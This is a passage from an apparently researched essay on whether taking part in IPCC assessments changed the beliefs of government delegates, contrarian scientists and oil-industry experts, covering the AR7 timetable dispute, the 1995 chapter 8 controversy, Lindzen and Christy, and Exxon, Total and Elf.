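Even if delegates do change their minds, their governments may later replace them or stop sending anyone. The United States has done the second.

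When the panel met in Istanbul in January 2024 to plan its seventh assessment, developed countries led by the United States tried to shorten the schedule for its reports over the objections of India and other developing countries, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the United States did not attend the panel's February 2025 session, according to the panel's own account, which Gourlay (2025) reports in *IPCC’s next assessment report stuck after contentious talks, including on carbon removals*.

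On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American departments and agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, according to Carbon Brief's Q&A on the American exit (2026). The United States had been the IPCC's biggest funder, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

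The administration gave cost and national interest as its reasons for withdrawing. It called the organisations "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful" (quoted in *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, 2026), and the order's title describes them as contrary to American interests (*Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, McBrien, 2026). Neither reason concerns whether the IPCC's findings are true.

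Within two years the United States went from leading the push for faster reports to leaving the panel, and no discovery about the climate explains the reversal. American officials who learned something in earlier sessions may still believe it, but some have presumably left the government, and the rest work for an administration that does not want their view represented. The United States is only one country, and an unusually divided one, but an assessment body that hopes to influence governments by educating their delegates can lose that influence after an election.

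### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The governments that stayed have failed for nearly three years to agree on a detailed publication timetable. In Istanbul they decided only that the three working group reports would appear in 2028 or 2029 and the Synthesis Report in late 2029. They left the details to their next session and have not agreed on them at any session since.

The issue is the global stocktake, a review of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the second will end at the UN climate conference in November 2028. Only reports published before then can inform it. The Bureau did not choose the authors until August 2025, so they would have less than three years to meet a 2028 deadline.

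Governments narrowed seven proposals to four at the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for Third World Network, lists the four.

| Option | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | Working Group III (mitigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
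| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four options schedule the physical science report for April or May 2028. Governments are fighting over the other two reports, which cover the damage, who needs help and how to cut emissions. Only options 1 and 4 deliver both before the stocktake ends. This matches what Rietig saw at the climate talks, where the blocs accepted the IPCC's findings on warming and fought over the consequences. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Working Group I usually reports first and no government had to give anything up to keep it there.

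Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the other two reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), which draws on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They argued that a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and threaten the panel's scientific independence. Kenya has also asked for more time, saying that scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish research before the cut-off or to take leave for unpaid work. Its delegate, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive".

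The objection about inclusion has substance, since few contributors to the last assessment came from the Global South. But the group of least developed countries, whose scientists have the fewest resources, wants the reports in time for the stocktake. Zambia argued that the panel could meet the 2028 date and still protect developing countries' participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving their experts more support. A government mainly concerned with inclusion would have reason to take that proposal seriously, unlike one that mainly wanted to keep the findings out of the stocktake. Delegates from either government could make the same argument about inclusion.

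The long fight over the reports' dates suggests that governments don't expect the reports to be ignored. The researcher writing in The Conversation argues that the panel has become more political because its reports matter more, particularly since the Paris Agreement made them a direct input to the stocktake. A government can accept all of a report's findings and still want it published after the negotiations it would complicate.

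The Addis Ababa session ended without a timetable or a budget. It was the sixth session in a row at which governments had failed to agree on the dates, according to Carbon Brief's Q&A on the meeting (2026). When they resumed online in early December, they approved a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* puts the budget at about 10 million Swiss francs. According to a French diplomatic source it quotes, opponents of the 2028 date first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, but gave up when countries from five continents combined against them and China joined the majority.

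China was among the countries asking for more time in October, and in November it backed Kenya's call for a slower schedule at the UN climate conference in Antalya, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026). If the French source is right, China changed its position on the budget within weeks. It may have decided that depriving the panel of money went too far, or that it did not want to be part of a shrinking minority. The source, who was on the winning side, did not mention any change in what China's officials believe. China has not said that it accepts the 2028 date, which governments will discuss again in Singapore in March 2027.

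## Whether contrarian scientists changed their beliefs

Contrarian scientists should be easier to study than government delegates, who speak on instructions, because university scientists can usually say what they think. Some have described their work for the IPCC at length, but their accounts are thin evidence about learning. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied dissenting climate scientists in the United States through interviews and fieldwork, but did not measure what they believed before and after they worked on a report. The alternative is to compare scientists' public statements over time, but a scientist known as a critic has reasons to keep sounding like one.

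The hope that critics will learn by taking part depends on four assumptions:

1. Critics agree to join, and they stay.
2. Inside the process they meet evidence or arguments that they would have missed or ignored outside it.
3. They judge that evidence by the same standards as the other authors.
4. Their earlier public statements do not stop them from changing their minds.

In the dispute over the IPCC's 1995 report, one participant changed his mind, and another left and accused its authors of tampering.

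### The chapter 8 dispute

In its Second Assessment Report the IPCC concluded for the first time that human activity was more likely than not a significant cause of global warming. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) explains what had changed. Earlier climate models that included only carbon dioxide implied that the Earth should have warmed by about 1°C over the previous century, but it had warmed by about half that. Edwards and Schneider say that critics such as Pat Michaels of the University of Virginia were right to point out the mismatch. Modellers then added sulphate aerosols, particles from burning coal and oil that cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere. The pattern of warming in the models now resembled the observed one, and increasingly so over time, as expected if the human influence was growing. The pattern alone still had about a 10 per cent chance of being random,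 so the IPCC also relied on physical theory and records of past climates.

Ben Santer, who led the work on chapter 8, presented this evidence to about six dozen climate scientists in Asheville, North Carolina, in July 1995. The session lasted for hours, and after dinner about a dozen of the scientists spent nearly three more hours on the final paragraph of the summary's section on detection. The meeting changed the chapter's wording but left its basic conclusions largely intact.

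That November, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the summary. Several of them, mostly from oil-exporting and developing countries, objected to chapter 8, and Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping it from the report. The chair asked the objectors to work out new wording with the authors. Delegates from more than half a dozen countries spent most of a day on this with about six authors, including Schneider. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody, then objected again when Santer presented the result. The Kenyan delegate replied that his delegation was also small but he had attended, and that he was now convinced the chapter was well written. In Edwards and Schneider's account, this stopped the opposition from spreading. On 29 November governments approved a summary stating that the balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate".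 Most of the paragraph containing that phrase lists uncertainties.

The Kenyan delegate's change of mind comes close to cross-coalition learning. He was a trained scientist who had opposed the chapter in public, and he reversed himself after working through the evidence with its authors. He told Schneider privately that his government might not approve, so he was probably not following instructions. But Schneider, who sat next to him, wrote the account from memory and was a party to the later dispute. The delegate also said that seeing an honest and open debate had convinced him, so he may have learned more about the authors than about the climate. He had made his proposal at the same meeting, so it was easier to withdraw than a position he had defended for years.

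Fred Singer, a contrarian who ran his own campaign group, also attended the Madrid plenary and raised objections from the floor. The following summer he wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* that someone had "tampered with" chapter 8 for political purposes.

He was referring to edits that Santer made in early December, after the Madrid meeting, with authorisation from John Houghton, co-chair of Working Group I. *The IPCC* (1996), a paper by the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, lists them. Santer deleted the chapter's concluding summary, including a statement that "no study to date has positively attributed all or part" of the observed change to human causes. He also removed the answer "We do not know" to the question of when scientists would identify a human effect. He changed a statement that few if any scientists would claim "unambiguous" attribution to say that few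 would claim it was "completely unambiguous".

On 12 June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made the charge famous in the *Wall Street Journal*. He alleged that the chapter's authors had corrupted peer review by removing signs of scientists' doubts after governments had accepted the text, in breach of IPCC rules. Seitz had not attended the meetings, and he had not asked Santer or the IPCC whether anyone had authorised the edits.

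Santer and about 40 colleagues, including Schneider, replied in a letter. They argued that the rules required authors to respond to comments from reviewers and from the Madrid meeting. They had cut the concluding summary because no other chapter had one. The IPCC's leaders wrote separately and quoted the US government, which in its review of the chapter had called it "essential" that the authors modify their text after Madrid.

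Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance. The chapter's authors had good reason to think they were acting properly, since acceptance does not involve line-by-line review and no member government backed the charge. But Edwards and Schneider concede that Seitz's reading of the rules was not completely implausible, and they fault the IPCC for never defining when a chapter became final. The two sides also disagree about which version governments accepted. The Global Climate Coalition maintained that the full Panel accepted the original chapter in Rome in mid-December, while Edwards and Schneider say it accepted the version that Santer had already revised. If Edwards and Schneider are right, the Panel did accept the published text, although nobody had reviewed it again after the revisions.

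There is no sign that the dispute over Santer's edits to the chapter changed anyone's view of the climate. Santer may well have acted in good faith and still tilted the chapter. An editorial in *Nature* called the lobby's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but said the edits may have caused a "subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions. Lahsen, who studied the affair separately, saw group thinking on all sides, according to *Merchants of Doubt and Conspiracy* (2010), a blog post that calls the dispute a tempest in a teapot. Santer spent most of his summer answering accusations, and the IPCC tightened its rules in 1999.

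### Two critics among the lead authors

Seitz never took part in the IPCC's work, so his case is not evidence of how participation affects a scientist's beliefs. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, were both lead authors of the Third Assessment Report of 2001. Lindzen worked on chapter 7, which covered the physical processes that determine how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He testified to the same Senate committee before and after this work, so *Statement Concerning Global Warming* (Lindzen, 1997) can be roughly compared with *Testimony of Richard S. Lindzen* (Lindzen, 2001).

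| Subject | July 1997 | May 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence on climate | The 1995 statement is trivial and probably incorrect | People have some impact, as a butterfly does, but claims that they caused any of the warming rest on unreliable models |
| Feedbacks that amplify warming in models | The most important one has little basis | They have no empirical or theoretical foundation, and his own research suggests a strong feedback in the other direction |
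| The IPCC | Biased in how it defined its task, but open about the weaknesses of its projections | Its report is flawed and biased, and its coordinators pressed authors to soften criticism of models |

Lindzen had, if anything, moved further from the consensus. He accepted several basic points, including that the planet had probably warmed and that added carbon dioxide was more likely to warm it than to cool it, but he attached little importance to them. Writing about a National Academy of Sciences report the same year, he argued that agreement on such statements "tells us almost nothing relevant to policy discussions" (quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why The "Sense Of Congress On Climate Change" Provision Should Be Stripped*). Counting him among the scientists who agreed with the report's basic statements would have been correct but would have shown very little about his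 views.

His testimony also shows how the same evidence can persuade some experts and make others more sceptical. Chapter 8 used aerosols to explain why the models had predicted too much warming. Lindzen thought modellers were using an uncertain, unmeasured effect to disguise an error, which made their models impossible to check. Both sides could agree that adding aerosols improved the match with observations, but they disagreed about whether anyone knew the size of the aerosol effect independently of that match. Better measurements of aerosols might have changed Lindzen's mind, but more model runs would not, because he thought all the models shared the same mistakes about clouds and water vapour. In the updating formula, this gave him a reason to set w near zero however many models agreed.

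Lindzen said the writing was mostly good-tempered. Several people worked on every few pages and usually settled their disagreements "in a civilized manner". But he said the coordinators went round the drafting sessions asking authors to tone down criticism of models, and sometimes responded to refusals with personal attacks. He was also angry that the Summary for Policymakers reduced his chapter, with its many criticisms of models, to a sentence about improved understanding. This is only his account, and he already had a grievance against the IPCC, having complained in 1997 that it had listed him as a contributor against his wishes. *UN Report Blasted By One of its Own Authors*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group opposed to climate regulation, adds that the IPCC had ignored his comments as a reviewer in 1990 and 1995.

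Christy's case lacks a baseline, because he first contributed in 1992 and the objections he describes date from 2001 or later. He described them to the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC in June 2010, according to a copy of his testimony on a blog (Hockey Schtick, *Transcript IAC 15 June 2010 Montreal*, 2010). In 2001 he had complained to the National Academy of Sciences that the IPCC oversold the "hockey stick", a graph showing sharp recent warming after centuries of relative stability. He said the product worried him more than the process at that stage. In an essay that Curry (2014) posted on her blog, he went further and described a tendency within the IPCC to attribute any change in the climate to greenhouse gases.

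John Christy had many chances to hear the other side. He was in the room at Asheville when Santer presented the evidence for chapter 8, and he contributed to several later reports. In November 2007 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he saw "neither the developing catastrophe nor the smoking gun". The campaign group DeSmog reproduces the passage in its profile of him, *John R. Christy*.

Neither man's public position softened, but two people are a tiny sample, and testimony to politicians shows only what a scientist is willing to say in front of allies and opponents. Either may have revised narrower beliefs that never came up. Participating made their dissent more useful to the IPCC's opponents, who could now quote an insider. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, for example, titled one piece *IPCC Report Criticized by One of Its Lead Authors*.

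### Who joins and who leaves

The IPCC can choose authors only from people willing to do the work, however wide a range of views it wants. Lindzen claimed in 2001, without giving figures, that most of the best American climate researchers avoided the panel because it took too much time, and that scientists from countries with little climate research tended to support it because it brought them prestige. If he was right, agreement among IPCC authors partly reflects which scientists wanted to take part.

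A contrarian who accepts years of unpaid drafting is probably more open to the other side than one who stays away and writes for newspapers, so Lindzen and Christy should have been easier to persuade than Seitz or Singer. They kept their positions anyway, which is evidence against the idea that participation is enough to change a contrarian's mind. This evidence is weaker if they joined mainly to influence the text.

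Some critics leave the author teams. The American hurricane researcher Chris Landsea resigned as an author in 2005 to protest a senior colleague's public remarks linking hurricanes to global warming. The economist Richard Tol left the team drafting a 2014 summary because he found the draft too alarmist. Neither man fits the contrarian label well, because both quarrels were about the consequences of warming, not its cause. But departures like these leave a more united team even if nobody has changed their mind. They also tend to be public, which makes it harder for a critic to come back and concede a point.

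Critics can also reject an author team before it starts work. According to E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author*, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who often writes about the IPCC's treatment of extreme weather, objected to the choice of Friederike Otto as an author for the next report. Otto co-founded a group that estimates how much climate change contributed to particular disasters. Readers who share Pielke's objection may discount her chapter regardless of its evidence.

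Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, changed his mind as supporters of inclusion hope sceptics will, but he did so outside the IPCC. He had doubted the existing temperature records and led his own analysis of the data. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause. His own team had chosen the data and methods, so he could not blame the result on bias among IPCC authors, and as its public face he gained credit for accepting it. His case does not show how often independent analysis changes sceptics' minds, because sceptics who ran their own analyses and kept their views would have attracted much less attention.

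### Why the evidence may not be enough

In *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse* (2008), Lahsen looked to the careers of three physicists, Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, to explain why they joined the movement against environmental regulation. The three had founded and led the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. They had built their careers during the Cold War, when nuclear physicists had the highest prestige in science. From the 1970s on, as environmentalism spread, they lost influence and the research they valued lost funding, while climate modelling, which they considered inferior science, grew. Lahsen concludes that they were defending their idea of science and their own standing within it.

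Lahsen later found a milder form of the same unease among meteorologists in universities and federal laboratories, whom she calls "mainstream skeptics". *Anatomy of dissent* (Curry, 2013) quotes her paper at length. These meteorologists published in scientific journals, cared about the environment and mostly kept quiet about their doubts. Many worked from observations or theory and had watched modellers take over their field and, in the case of the observational researchers, much of their funding. One said that modellers "haven't put the time in thinking how the atmosphere works". Schneider defended the modellers' approach to Lahsen on moral grounds, arguing that by the time scientists had complete data, anyone could learn the answer by going outside to look.

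These interviews suggest that contrarians and IPCC authors may not share standards of evidence. The two groups have similar degrees and read the same journals, but many of their members disagree about whether a model's output is evidence or only an aid to thinking. One older meteorologist told Lahsen that the IPCC troubled him because it looked for consensus and did not "aggressively seek to disprove its own hypothesis". A professional forum is based on the assumption that everyone would recognise the same mistakes. When they don't, each side can follow its own norms faithfully and become more certain that the other is careless.

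Resentment over lost status is hard to separate from scientific disagreement. A meteorologist who lost a grant to modellers may resent them and also be right that their models handle clouds badly. Modellers gained money and recognition from concern about climate change, so status could also explain their views, as Lindzen argued in 2001. Curry, a climatologist sympathetic to some of the critics, noticed that nearly all of Lahsen's interviewees seemed to be her own age or older. If scientists form their ideas of good evidence early in their careers, a field may shift mostly because older members retire.

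According to Jonathan Gilligan's comment on Pielke's post *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen* (2008), Harvey Brooks proposed a simple way to check whether a dispute is open to evidence in the mid-1980s, asking each participant what finding would convince them that they were wrong. Research can address the dispute if the participants agree on what would count as proof, but Brooks regarded it as political if they don't. Asking Lindzen and Santer this question in 1995 would have been useful.

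### Critics as a check on the text

Including critics could be worthwhile even if none of them ever changes position, because their objections may improve the report. Michaels was right to object to models that included only carbon dioxide, and the case for human influence became much stronger once modellers could answer him. But his objection could have reached them without the IPCC. The discussion at Asheville changed the wording of chapter 8, and Lindzen called the 1995 report the "most subdued and reserved" that the IPCC had produced. His praise is credible because he was a critic, but it does not show that critics made the report more cautious.

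Review is the easiest way for critics to contribute, and *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by Edwards in De Pryck and Hulme's volume, describes its limits. Authors must respond even to comments that dispute the whole framing of an issue. Edwards notes that some reviewers of the Sixth Assessment Report asked authors to consider blogs and personal "audits" that no journal had reviewed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that authors may ignore criticism. Authors can indeed answer a comment without accepting it, because an author who had to accept every comment could not write a coherent chapter.

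Opening review to everyone also has drawbacks. Almost anyone who promised confidentiality could register to see drafts of the Fifth Assessment Report, according to a commentary published by the London School of Economics. One sceptic posted the draft chapters online, and another, Christopher Monckton, boasted of being an "expert reviewer".

When the chapter 8 dispute broke out, the IPCC's rules already required reports to describe controversial views, particularly those that mattered to the political debate. The Global Climate Coalition quoted that rule against Santer's edits. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC and recommended a way to check that authors followed the rule. Lead authors would document that they had considered a range of scientific views, and each chapter's senior authors and review editors would ensure that properly documented alternatives received due consideration.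 Authors did not have to give every view equal weight. The Council also criticised the Fourth Assessment Report for vague statements of "high confidence" that the literature did not sufficiently support. Christy cites this finding as confirmation of his own complaints.

Such a record lets readers see whether an objection received a serious answer, without requiring anyone to pretend to agree. It would have helped Lindzen less, since his objections appeared in his chapter but were left out of the summary.

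## Whether industry experts and companies changed their beliefs

Lindzen and Christy spoke for themselves, but whether a company changed its beliefs depends on whose beliefs are meant. Companies employed scientists who wrote and reviewed IPCC chapters. Trade associations hired experts to follow the assessments and explain them to member firms. Lobbyists attended sessions as observers, a status open to organisations other than governments. Executives set the firm's public position and may never have read an IPCC report.

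People who want industry experts in an assessment hope that they will learn the science there and then persuade their executives. But the experts may already know the science, or they may learn it and fail to persuade the executives.

### Observers on the floor

Oil and coal representatives attended the session where Working Group I approved its first summary, for the IPCC's 1990 report. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how these sessions work, describes a three-day meeting of authors, delegates from 35 countries, environmental groups and industry. The loose rules of the time let observers speak and propose wording, and lobbyists on both sides did so to press their interests.

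Lobbyists lost much of this access during the approval of the 1995 report in Madrid, when the working group's co-chair asked them to leave the floor to governments. Singer objected from the floor at that session, so the request either came after his remarks or did not stop him. The co-chair had good reason to ask, since a text that lobbyists had helped to word would have been easy to dismiss. But the request also ended the only part of the approval in which lobbyists had to defend a wording in front of scientists and opponents. Lobbyists who want a sentence changed now have to get a delegation to ask for it, which takes political contacts more than knowledge of the climate.

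It is hard to tell whether anyone learned much in the IPCC's early sessions. Part of what we know about them comes from Jeremy Leggett, a Greenpeace geologist and an opponent of the industry lobbyists he describes. *Advocate Expertise and the Making of Global Climate Assessments in the 1990s*, a presentation to a history of science conference in July 2026, follows Leggett and Michael Oppenheimer, a physicist at the Environmental Defense Fund. Both men observed and contributed to the assessments, where they could argue with industry's experts over what counted as credible evidence. The presentation concludes that taking part drew the campaigners into the IPCC's way of working, including its assumption that good science leads to good policy. Something similar may have happened to industry's experts, but they could have adopted the IPCC's style of argument without changing their beliefs about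 the climate.

### What Exxon's scientists knew before the IPCC existed

In July 1977, eleven years before governments set up the IPCC, the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs implied that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon later built its own climate models, usually with academic partners.

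Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had produced twelve with their own models and taken the other four from outside research. The researchers compared each projection's predicted rate of warming with the observed rate from the year of publication to 2019, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error.

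Ten of the 16 projections passed. Several were high or low variants of the same forecast, and when Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table only once, ten out of twelve passed. On average the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 per cent is a perfect match with observations and zero is no better than predicting no change. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent and the academic and government ones 69. The best was a 1985 projection by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery, which scored 99.

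Other companies had access to similar knowledge. Between 1979 and 1983 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, ran a task force to share climate research. According to Supran's testimony to the US Senate Budget Committee, it included senior scientists and engineers from nearly every large oil company, such as Mobil, Texaco and Shell.

These scientists knew without the IPCC's help that burning oil would warm the planet. Haroon Kheshgi, an Exxon scientist who became an IPCC author, had published a projection with two academics in 1994 that turned out to have a skill score of 97 per cent. He brought expertise to the panel, which is a good reason to invite industry scientists, but his case is not evidence that participation changes their beliefs.

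The company's leaders described the science very differently. The table compares some of what Supran and colleagues found in the scientists' work with public statements made in or after 1999, the year Exxon merged with Mobil.

| Subject | What Exxon's scientists reported | What ExxonMobil said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of climate models | Their own modelling was "state of the art" (1985) | Projections rest on "completely unproven" models or speculation (Lee Raymond, chief executive, 1999) |
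| Global cooling | Carbon dioxide would overwhelm any natural cooling (1977) | People were worried about global cooling in the 1970s (press release, 2001) |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (1979–1985) | Uncertainties still limit judgements about the human role (2004) |
| Effect of 600 rather than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide | About 1.3°C more warming (1982) | Not really known, because the models are "not that good" (Rex Tillerson, chief executive, 2015) |

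ExxonMobil and its defenders deny that the company foresaw the danger while working to delay action. Part of the defence has some merit. Company scientists published five of the twelve documents containing projections in the open literature, so those forecasts were hardly secret. Nobody in 1985 could know that the projections would prove accurate, and Lindzen, who did not need Exxon's data, distrusted all such models. Raymond may have distrusted them too. Supran and colleagues show what scientists told management, but the documents they cite cannot show whether management believed it.

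Sincere doubt does not explain everything the industry did, though. An internal Exxon memo from 1988 described a strategy of emphasising uncertainty in the science of global warming. The company's own scientists had put the uncertainty in their projections at about 21 per cent either way, close to independent researchers' estimate of 16 per cent, and had never suggested that warming might not happen. Someone who doubted the models would have had reason to find out how large the uncertainty was and report it, but the memo was about what the public should hear.

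Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. Readers may want to allow for this in the passages about intent, but it matters little for the comparison of forecasts with temperatures, which anyone with the documents can repeat.

### The Global Climate Coalition's primer

The Global Climate Coalition, which attacked chapter 8 of the 1995 report, was a lobby group of oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests that operated from 1989 to 2001. Its own experts thought some of its arguments were weak. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a chemical engineer at Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for the group. The document came to light years later in lawsuits involving car dealers. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* summarises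 it.

Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and of the potential impact of human emissions on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". He thought the theories of contrarian scientists, including Lindzen and Pat Michaels, raised interesting questions but did "not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account. That same month the coalition's newsletter cited both men and promoted the idea that the warming was probably natural. Members later cut Bernstein's acknowledgement of what scientists agreed on and the last five pages of the primer, where he had criticised the contrarians.

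Accounts of this episode often claim more than the documents support. In 2009, Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* that the coalition had gone on disputing the science in a public briefing paper against its experts' advice. The *Times* had to publish a correction, according to SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists. A later version of the briefing acknowledged a consensus that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming, and described the disagreement as being about how fast and how far temperatures would rise. The coalition distributed that version in 1998, and it existed in some form as early as 1995. Revkin called the error the worst of his career but pointed out that this version also left out the critique of the contrarians.

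The coalition repeated some of its experts' conclusions in public, but not their opinion that its scientific allies were wrong. This is arguably the more revealing omission. The lobby could accept the basic physics and still say that the effect would be small, but publishing Bernstein's critique would have discredited scientists whose arguments it was using.

The primer is weaker evidence that the IPCC had persuaded anyone. According to DeSmog's *When Deniers Deny Their Own*, the committee behind it may have disagreed with the IPCC's new finding that human activity was already warming the climate. If so, the committee accepted what scientists had agreed on for years but resisted the only new conclusion. Governments had approved that conclusion only the month before, though drafts had circulated for longer. Bernstein had also belonged to an oil industry working group on climate change, so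 he had other ways to learn the science.

Bernstein later used his knowledge of the IPCC in work for industry and a think tank. *Critical Issues in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Third Assessment Report* (Bernstein, 2001) examined the panel's new report for a trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, which stated that the paper did not necessarily represent its views. One section discussed whether the IPCC knew enough to assess climate change. Bernstein also prepared a report for the Marshall Institute, the think tank that Seitz had helped to found, taking the IPCC's assessments as his starting point. Someone who knows the reports in detail can use that knowledge to find their weak points as well as to accept their conclusions. This work does not prove that he had changed his mind since 1995, because clients choose the questions a consultant writes about.

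### How the French companies learned from Exxon

The best evidence that people in the oil industry changed their minds about the climate comes from France, where they learned from another oil company. *Early warnings and emerging accountability* (Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta, 2021) uses Total's archives and interviews with former staff to trace fifty years of the company's statements. The archives also cover Elf, a French rival that Total absorbed in 1999.

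In 1971, Total's magazine printed a warning about carbon dioxide by the geographer François Durand-Dastès. He predicted that it would reach 400 parts per million by about 2010, five years before it did, and described the possible consequences as catastrophic. The magazines of Total and Elf did not mention the subject from 1972 to 1988. Bonneuil and colleagues treat the article as proof that Total had been warned, but the warning was public. Total printed about 6,000 copies, and anyone could read one in the French National Library. The researchers could not establish whether Total's engineers and executives also avoided the subject among themselves.

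Elf's case is clearer because its environmental director, Bernard Tramier, described the moment he became concerned. He recalled a 1984 meeting in Houston of the International Petroleum Industry Environmental Conservation Association (IPIECA), a global oil industry group, where Exxon's staff, who had kept quiet about their own research, told the other companies how serious the problem was. Tramier gave this account 36 years later, but a document from the time supports it. In early 1986 he told Elf's executive committee that all the models predicted warming, that the amount was still uncertain, and that the industry would have to prepare to defend itself.

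In the terms of the advocacy coalition framework, Tramier learned within his own coalition. He trusted Exxon's scientists and adopted both their belief about the climate and their view of what it meant for the business. He now considered the problem real but saw it above all as a threat of new taxes, so his policy core beliefs did not change.

IPIECA formed a working group on climate change in 1988. Duane LeVine of Exxon chaired it, and its members included Flannery, Bernstein and Tramier. LeVine told member companies that he did not believe science had demonstrated a human effect on the climate. He advised them to stress uncertainty, the cost of action and policies that would not threaten their main business. Tramier later said that Elf had been "a follower of Exxon", because the French firms lacked the means to influence scientists, the IPCC or the UN talks. He maintained that they had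 not known enough to justify taxes or large cuts in emissions, which is probably the fairest statement of the companies' case.

Flannery made a similar argument at IPIECA's symposium in Rome in April 1992. In his paper, he described model projections as controversial and unconfirmed and said that scientists were unlikely to be able to confirm or refute them for at least a decade. The second claim was defensible, because Exxon's internal estimates had put detection anywhere between 1995 and 2005. The first is harder to reconcile with the confidence in his models that he had expressed to colleagues seven years earlier. He may have become more cautious because newer and more complex models had appeared, or he may have adjusted his emphasis to suit each audience.

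Elf had its own representative in the IPCC, the engineer Jean-Paul Boch. He kept up with the science by placing young graduates in climate laboratories in Hamburg and the United States, where he needed "information and access". This suggests that the IPCC was not his main source of knowledge.

### One adviser replaces another

Two managers at Elf disagreed about strategy, and neither seems to have persuaded the other. In 1993 Francis Girault, the director of strategy, proposed that the company promote doubts about the greenhouse effect and support well-known scientists who would help its case. Tramier, who thought Girault was mainly worried about a tax, was by then uneasy with this approach. He wanted Elf to accept the science, cut emissions where that was cheap, and favour emissions trading over regulation.

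Philippe Jaffré, Elf's chief executive, eventually chose Tramier's approach. Tramier remembers telling him that the Kyoto climate conference would probably settle on cuts of 5 to 10 per cent and that Elf could manage 15 per cent without great expense. Jaffré announced the target in *Le Monde* in November 1997 and said that the company trusted the scientific community. He added that warming might take a century and that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide cost 30 francs in Guinea, against 230 in France.

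Elf's public position on climate science therefore changed a great deal in 1997, but the expert behind the new position had believed in warming since the mid-1980s, so anyone who judged Elf by its statements would have dated its learning about a decade late. Jaffré may have been persuaded by the science as well as by the price, though the only record of his conversation with the expert is about the price.

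Bonneuil and colleagues acknowledge that they are not neutral on this history. Franta has worked as a consulting expert on climate litigation, and Choquet held a research post partly funded by Total. A 2002 study concluded that Total had not engaged in open denial. Bonneuil and colleagues reply that the study lacked internal sources, and they can point to a 1992 article in Total's magazine in which the company's environmental director wrote that there was "no certainty about the impact of human activities".

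### Why BP and Shell left the coalition

BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition around the time of the Kyoto conference. If the evidence had persuaded them to leave, their departures would be the best sign that an IPCC report could change a company's beliefs, since the panel had reported a human influence on the climate only two years earlier.

A senior Shell employee later gave a different reason, saying that the company did not want to end up like the tobacco firms, "trapped in all their lies". Bonneuil and colleagues suggest that oil companies saw legal and reputational risks, and expected an international agreement whatever they did. This explanation is partly conjecture, and one employee's later account cannot establish a board's motives. But it fits the case of Elf, where records show that expected regulation and cheap cuts were part of the argument.

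The timing also counts against evidence as the main cause. Every oil company could read the same IPCC report, and Exxon's scientists understood it as well as anyone's. Yet ExxonMobil went on questioning the human role in warming until at least the early 2010s, while European companies stopped. The companies' surroundings differed. Bonneuil and colleagues describe denial as increasingly counterproductive in Europe, where campaigners were watching the companies closely. European oil firms had also just helped defeat a proposed tax on energy and carbon, which Elf estimated in 1994 would cost it about 4 billion francs a year. With the tax gone, they could accept the science at much less risk.

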